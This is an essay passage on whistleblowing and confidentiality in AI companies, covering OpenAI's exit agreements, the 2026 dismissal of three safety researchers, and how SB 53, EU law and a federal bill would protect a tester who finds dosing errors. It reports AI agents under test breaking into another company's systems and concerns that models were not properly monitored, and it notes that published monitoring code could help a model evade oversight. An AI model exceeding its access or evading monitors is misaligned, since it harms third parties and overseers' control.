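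Staff also disagreed about what the review was for. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews. If that was normal, the company held a paper that criticised Google's technology to a stricter standard. Dean may still have been right about the missing research, but that would be a reason to ask for a better paper and doesn't explain why Gebru couldn't know who had objected.

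Gebru lost her job while she was still asking for approval, so by the definition used here she hadn't yet reported anything externally. The paper appeared in March 2021 anyway, because Google couldn't stop the authors who worked elsewhere. Whistleblower law would probably have given her little protection, since a paper about the general risks of a technology contains no allegation that anyone broke the law.

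### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the work people do.

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, believing this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth. Vox reported on the agreements that May. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's shares and wouldn't in future, and it began releasing former employees from the promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause.

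People who have left a company normally find it easier to speak, because they no longer have a salary or promotion there to lose. OpenAI's exit agreement gave them something new to lose. It also made silence hard to interpret, because a former employee with nothing to criticise looked the same as one who had promised not to. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to work out which former employees might still be bound, and corrected its list as people replied. Chris Painter, METR's head of policy, reported not having signed. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, reported having recently been released from the agreement, so a senior evaluator of AI models had apparently been bound for a time not to criticise one of the largest companies that makes them.

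Kokotajlo then helped to write the June 2024 letter, known as "Right to Warn". Its signers asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

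In a passage that The Hill quotes, the signers argued that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal activity. They also said that some of them feared retaliation.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. This is a fair criticism, because readers couldn't judge the danger without details. But confidentiality agreements usually cover such details. Kokotajlo did give The New York Times one example, saying that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it.

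Michael Davis bases the duty to go public on an employee's own part in a wrong. On that account, Kokotajlo's duty would have ended when he resigned, but he evidently thought he still owed the public something.

### A letter that the companies supported

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The list of signers had 1,134 names when akrolsmir copied it that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and Willison later counted 1,324.

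Many of the signers' employers agreed with them, so signing the letter was not whistleblowing. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Nobody seems to have asked them why, but they may have worried about harassment, future employers or colleagues who disagreed.

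By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division, according to figures that Andrew Trask compiled and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share also doesn't show that its employees feel more responsible. Signing may feel safer when the chief executive has signed, or more colleagues may have passed the letter around.

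Seventy of the first signers left comments, and few of them wrote about their own duties. One exception was Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, who wrote that "every individual has a responsibility" to uphold the right development and use of AI. Swante Scholz, at Google, worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Many more described a problem that no one company could solve, including Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, who wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does".

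That is a reasonable view of the speed of AI research, which depends on many companies and at least two governments. But it would be a poor reason not to report the wrong drug doses, since one company can fix its own model without waiting for its competitors. The letter also named no fault in any model. A thousand people can sign a general statement at little risk to each, but only a few may know about a tenfold dose, so whoever reports it will be easy to identify.

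### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, who helped run its safety programmes.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else" and depend on outside experts to work out what to do about them. They also gave their reasons for the contacts and complained that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The table gives each person's account of what happened, taken mostly from their posts on X.

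| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong |
| Balesni | "Speaking too much" to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked |

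Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", meaning that the stated reasons hid the real one. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The three also denied leaking to the news site The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

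OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. In a memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

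OpenAI also told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that some of it involved that work. But OpenAI hasn't published the rules it says they broke or described a particular violation, so outsiders can't check its claim.

#### What was Korbak's job?

Nobody disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, but that doesn't mean he was allowed to say everything he said. A company might authorise an engineer to give an evaluator the records of one incident but not to discuss an unreleased model. If Korbak knowingly exceeded OpenAI's limits, having been assigned to talk to METR isn't a good defence. If OpenAI had set no clear limits, it dismissed him for doing an assigned task in a way it later disliked.

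Porter and colleagues' criteria for assigning a duty well, described earlier, show why this role was difficult. A contact for an outside investigation has to be open enough for the investigators to find out what went wrong, but also protect the company's secrets. These duties can conflict almost every day, and the contact has to guess which comes first unless someone has explained it.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time", while OpenAI referred to "clear policies". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can have a written rule that staff routinely ignore until somebody enforces it. An engineer who learns the job by watching colleagues may break the rule by following normal practice.

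Wang's case also depends on what her role allowed. Recruiting gave her a reason to read the executive's email, but only while she was doing that work. She says she still had access afterward because IT didn't act on her request. To judge whether she misused that access, someone would need to know which messages she opened and when.

More details emerged in late October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt were set to disappear. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR. Disappearing messages could mean the researchers wanted to hide something, but security professionals also use them to limit what a stolen phone can reveal. They also make it harder for the researchers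 to prove that they shared nothing confidential.

OpenAI had a similar case in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He described this as normal practice at the company. OpenAI denied dismissing him because of the security concerns he had raised. After two such disputes, an OpenAI researcher could reasonably want written permission before sending anything to an outsider.

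The dismissals may discourage reports whichever account is true. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI told them the opposite in its memo. An engineer who can't tell which to believe may avoid outside evaluators to be safe. The only evidence of such an effect so far comes from the three researchers, who have a stake in the dispute but know many of the people concerned.

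On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they wanted to know what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have made any public by early December.

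### California: the right job and a large enough disaster

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees, called "covered employees," of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They also may not use a contract to prevent such a report, so an agreement like OpenAI's old exit agreement couldn't lawfully stop a covered employee from making one.

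The law's definitions make this protection much narrower than it sounds:

- **Covered employee.** The person's job must be to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe or certain losses of control over a model.
- **Catastrophic risk.** A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
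- **Recipient.** The employee must tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

The tester in the drug-dose case would probably fail the first two tests. Their assignment was to measure accuracy, not to manage the risk of critical incidents. The 150 wrong doses a day could injure more than 50 people within a week, but each injury would be a separate accident, and none would involve a weapon, a crime or a model out of control. A colleague on the company's weapons-risk team would have a job that qualifies, but the harm still wouldn't. Shane Jones, who tested Microsoft's image generator in his free time, would have had trouble meeting either test.

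SB 53's list of who can receive a protected report would also be a problem for someone in Korbak's position. The law probably covers a safety researcher's job, but METR and journalists are neither government authorities nor part of the company. SB 53 therefore gives the clearest protection to an employee who reports to a manager or the government, and little to one who tells an outside evaluator first.

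Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They have to send the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Monthly updates would have helped someone like Jones, who complained that Microsoft gave him no tracking number. But they are too slow for a tester whose company will release its model in nine days.

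California's general whistleblower law could help the tester more. It protects any employee, whatever their job, who reasonably believes something is illegal and reports it to a government agency or a manager with authority to investigate. If the company had advertised that its model declines to give doses, the tester might reasonably believe that the company was breaking the law on false advertising. The tester may therefore have more protection when reporting that the model differs from its advertisement than when reporting that it could poison a child.

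### Europe: a broad group of people and a breach of the law

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects nearly everyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees and former employees, so job title matters much less than it does under SB 53. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the law's scope, so an honest mistake doesn't remove protection.

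The tester would have difficulty identifying a breach, because the AI Act sets no limit on how many wrong doses a chat model may give. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include serious effects on public health across the EU. The tester could argue that a model with millions of users creates such a risk if it gives tenfold doses. The company could answer that three errors in a test of 200 are an ordinary quality problem. Consumer and product-safety law, which the directive also covers, might give the tester a stronger case, depending on how the company sells the model.

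In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches. People can use it to file reports and exchange messages with the office anonymously, in any official EU language. The tool makes it easier to know whom to tell, though anonymity may not protect an engineer who reports the results of a test that only they ran.

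The directive's deadlines are also long for this case. An organisation has seven days to acknowledge a report and, in most cases, up to three months to say what it has done about it. People usually have to wait until an authority has failed to act before they go public. They don't have to wait if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger. A tenfold dose from a model that goes on sale in nine days might qualify, but the tester would be relying on a court to agree later.

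### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it as of December 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security weakness that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator or Congress. An employee who won a case could get their job back and twice the pay they had lost, and a company couldn't use a contract to make staff give up these rights.

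The public-health clause suits the tester much better than SB 53, because it requires neither a catastrophe nor a broken law. But its wording may not cover the earliest reports, because when the tester first tells the release manager about the doses, the company hasn't yet failed to respond. A court might protect the report anyway, since punishing the tester would itself be a poor response to the danger. The sponsors could remove the doubt by extending the clause to reports of the danger itself, as well as reports of the company's failure to respond.

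The table shows how these laws apply to a tester who reports the three wrong doses to a manager before the release, assuming the company is large enough for SB 53 to apply.

| Law | Does protection depend on the tester's job? | Must the harm be catastrophic? | Is the tester protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, unless the company has broken SB 53 itself | Probably not |
| California's general law | No | No, but the tester must suspect a violation of law | Perhaps, for example over false advertising |
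| EU directive | No, as long as the tester learned of the problem through work | No, but the tester must suspect a breach of EU law | Perhaps |
| Federal bill | No | No, but the danger must be substantial and specific | Probably, if it becomes law |

Even a law that clearly applies mostly helps employees after they have been punished for reporting a problem. A tester who loses their job may have to spend months or years on a case before winning any money. An engineer whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country well before then.

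### What companies promise

A company can protect more people than the law requires. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have all published documents on how staff can raise concerns, but these differ in what they cover.

OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy describes internal channels, including a hotline that takes anonymous reports, and says that staff may go to government agencies. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report possible breaches of that policy. It also said that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that such an agreement existed. This commitment on non-disparagement addresses the problem that Kokotajlo faced.

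Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework protects employees from retaliation if they raise concerns about the framework or the company's broader governance of AI, and lets them do so anonymously. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law, but it is a general document with little about AI models.

In the drug-dose case, the scope of a company's promise matters most. Anthropic's 2024 promise might not have helped the tester, because it covered only breaches of a policy about catastrophic risks. Microsoft's wording fits better because it covers AI governance, which plainly includes a release with known dosing errors. However, the company's earlier channels had done little for Jones.

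A company that has made one person responsible for serious faults could also promise that this person will answer any employee in writing before the model ships. The tester would then have much less need to know which law applies.

### Which secrets should staff keep?

Companies have good reasons for confidentiality. Staff can see customers' private conversations, unfixed security weaknesses and the code that monitors a model for bad behaviour. An employee who published the monitoring code could help attackers, or even the model itself, evade it. A single engineer may also be wrong. If the tester went to a newspaper after another team had filtered out the tenfold dose, patients might stop trusting a model that was now safe, and the company might become more secretive.

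Evaluators need confidentiality too. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records, and a company is unlikely to do that for an organisation whose contacts leak. A careless employee can therefore make outside checks harder to arrange. An employer that punishes staff for talking to evaluators can also make those checks less informative, because people who are afraid to answer questions reveal less. Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, though OpenAI said it remained committed to them.

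But a company decides what is confidential, and it can use that power to hide a danger as well as to protect a customer. Even honest executives may overrate their product and misjudge its risk. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI about monitoring did so internally, and the public learned of their warning only after the break-in. Kokotajlo's point about exit agreements is strongest here, because if former staff can't talk either, nobody outside the company can find out what it knew.

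Many disputes are easier to resolve when the employee leaves out company secrets that aren't needed to show the danger. To look into the wrong doses, a regulator needs the prompts, the answers, the model version and the release date, but not the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), the training data or any customer's name. The tester could withhold the weights, training data and names and still show that the model gave a dose ten times too high.

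That wouldn't remove every risk, because an unreleased model's answers may themselves be confidential. This risk gives the tester a reason to go to a manager first and then to a regulator, who can use confidential evidence without publishing it. De George's conditions for going public would also suggest this order. Going to a journalist might get a faster response, but the tester would have less legal protection and less control over what became public. After the release, anyone could type the same 200 prompts into the model, so the wrong doses would no longer be secret.
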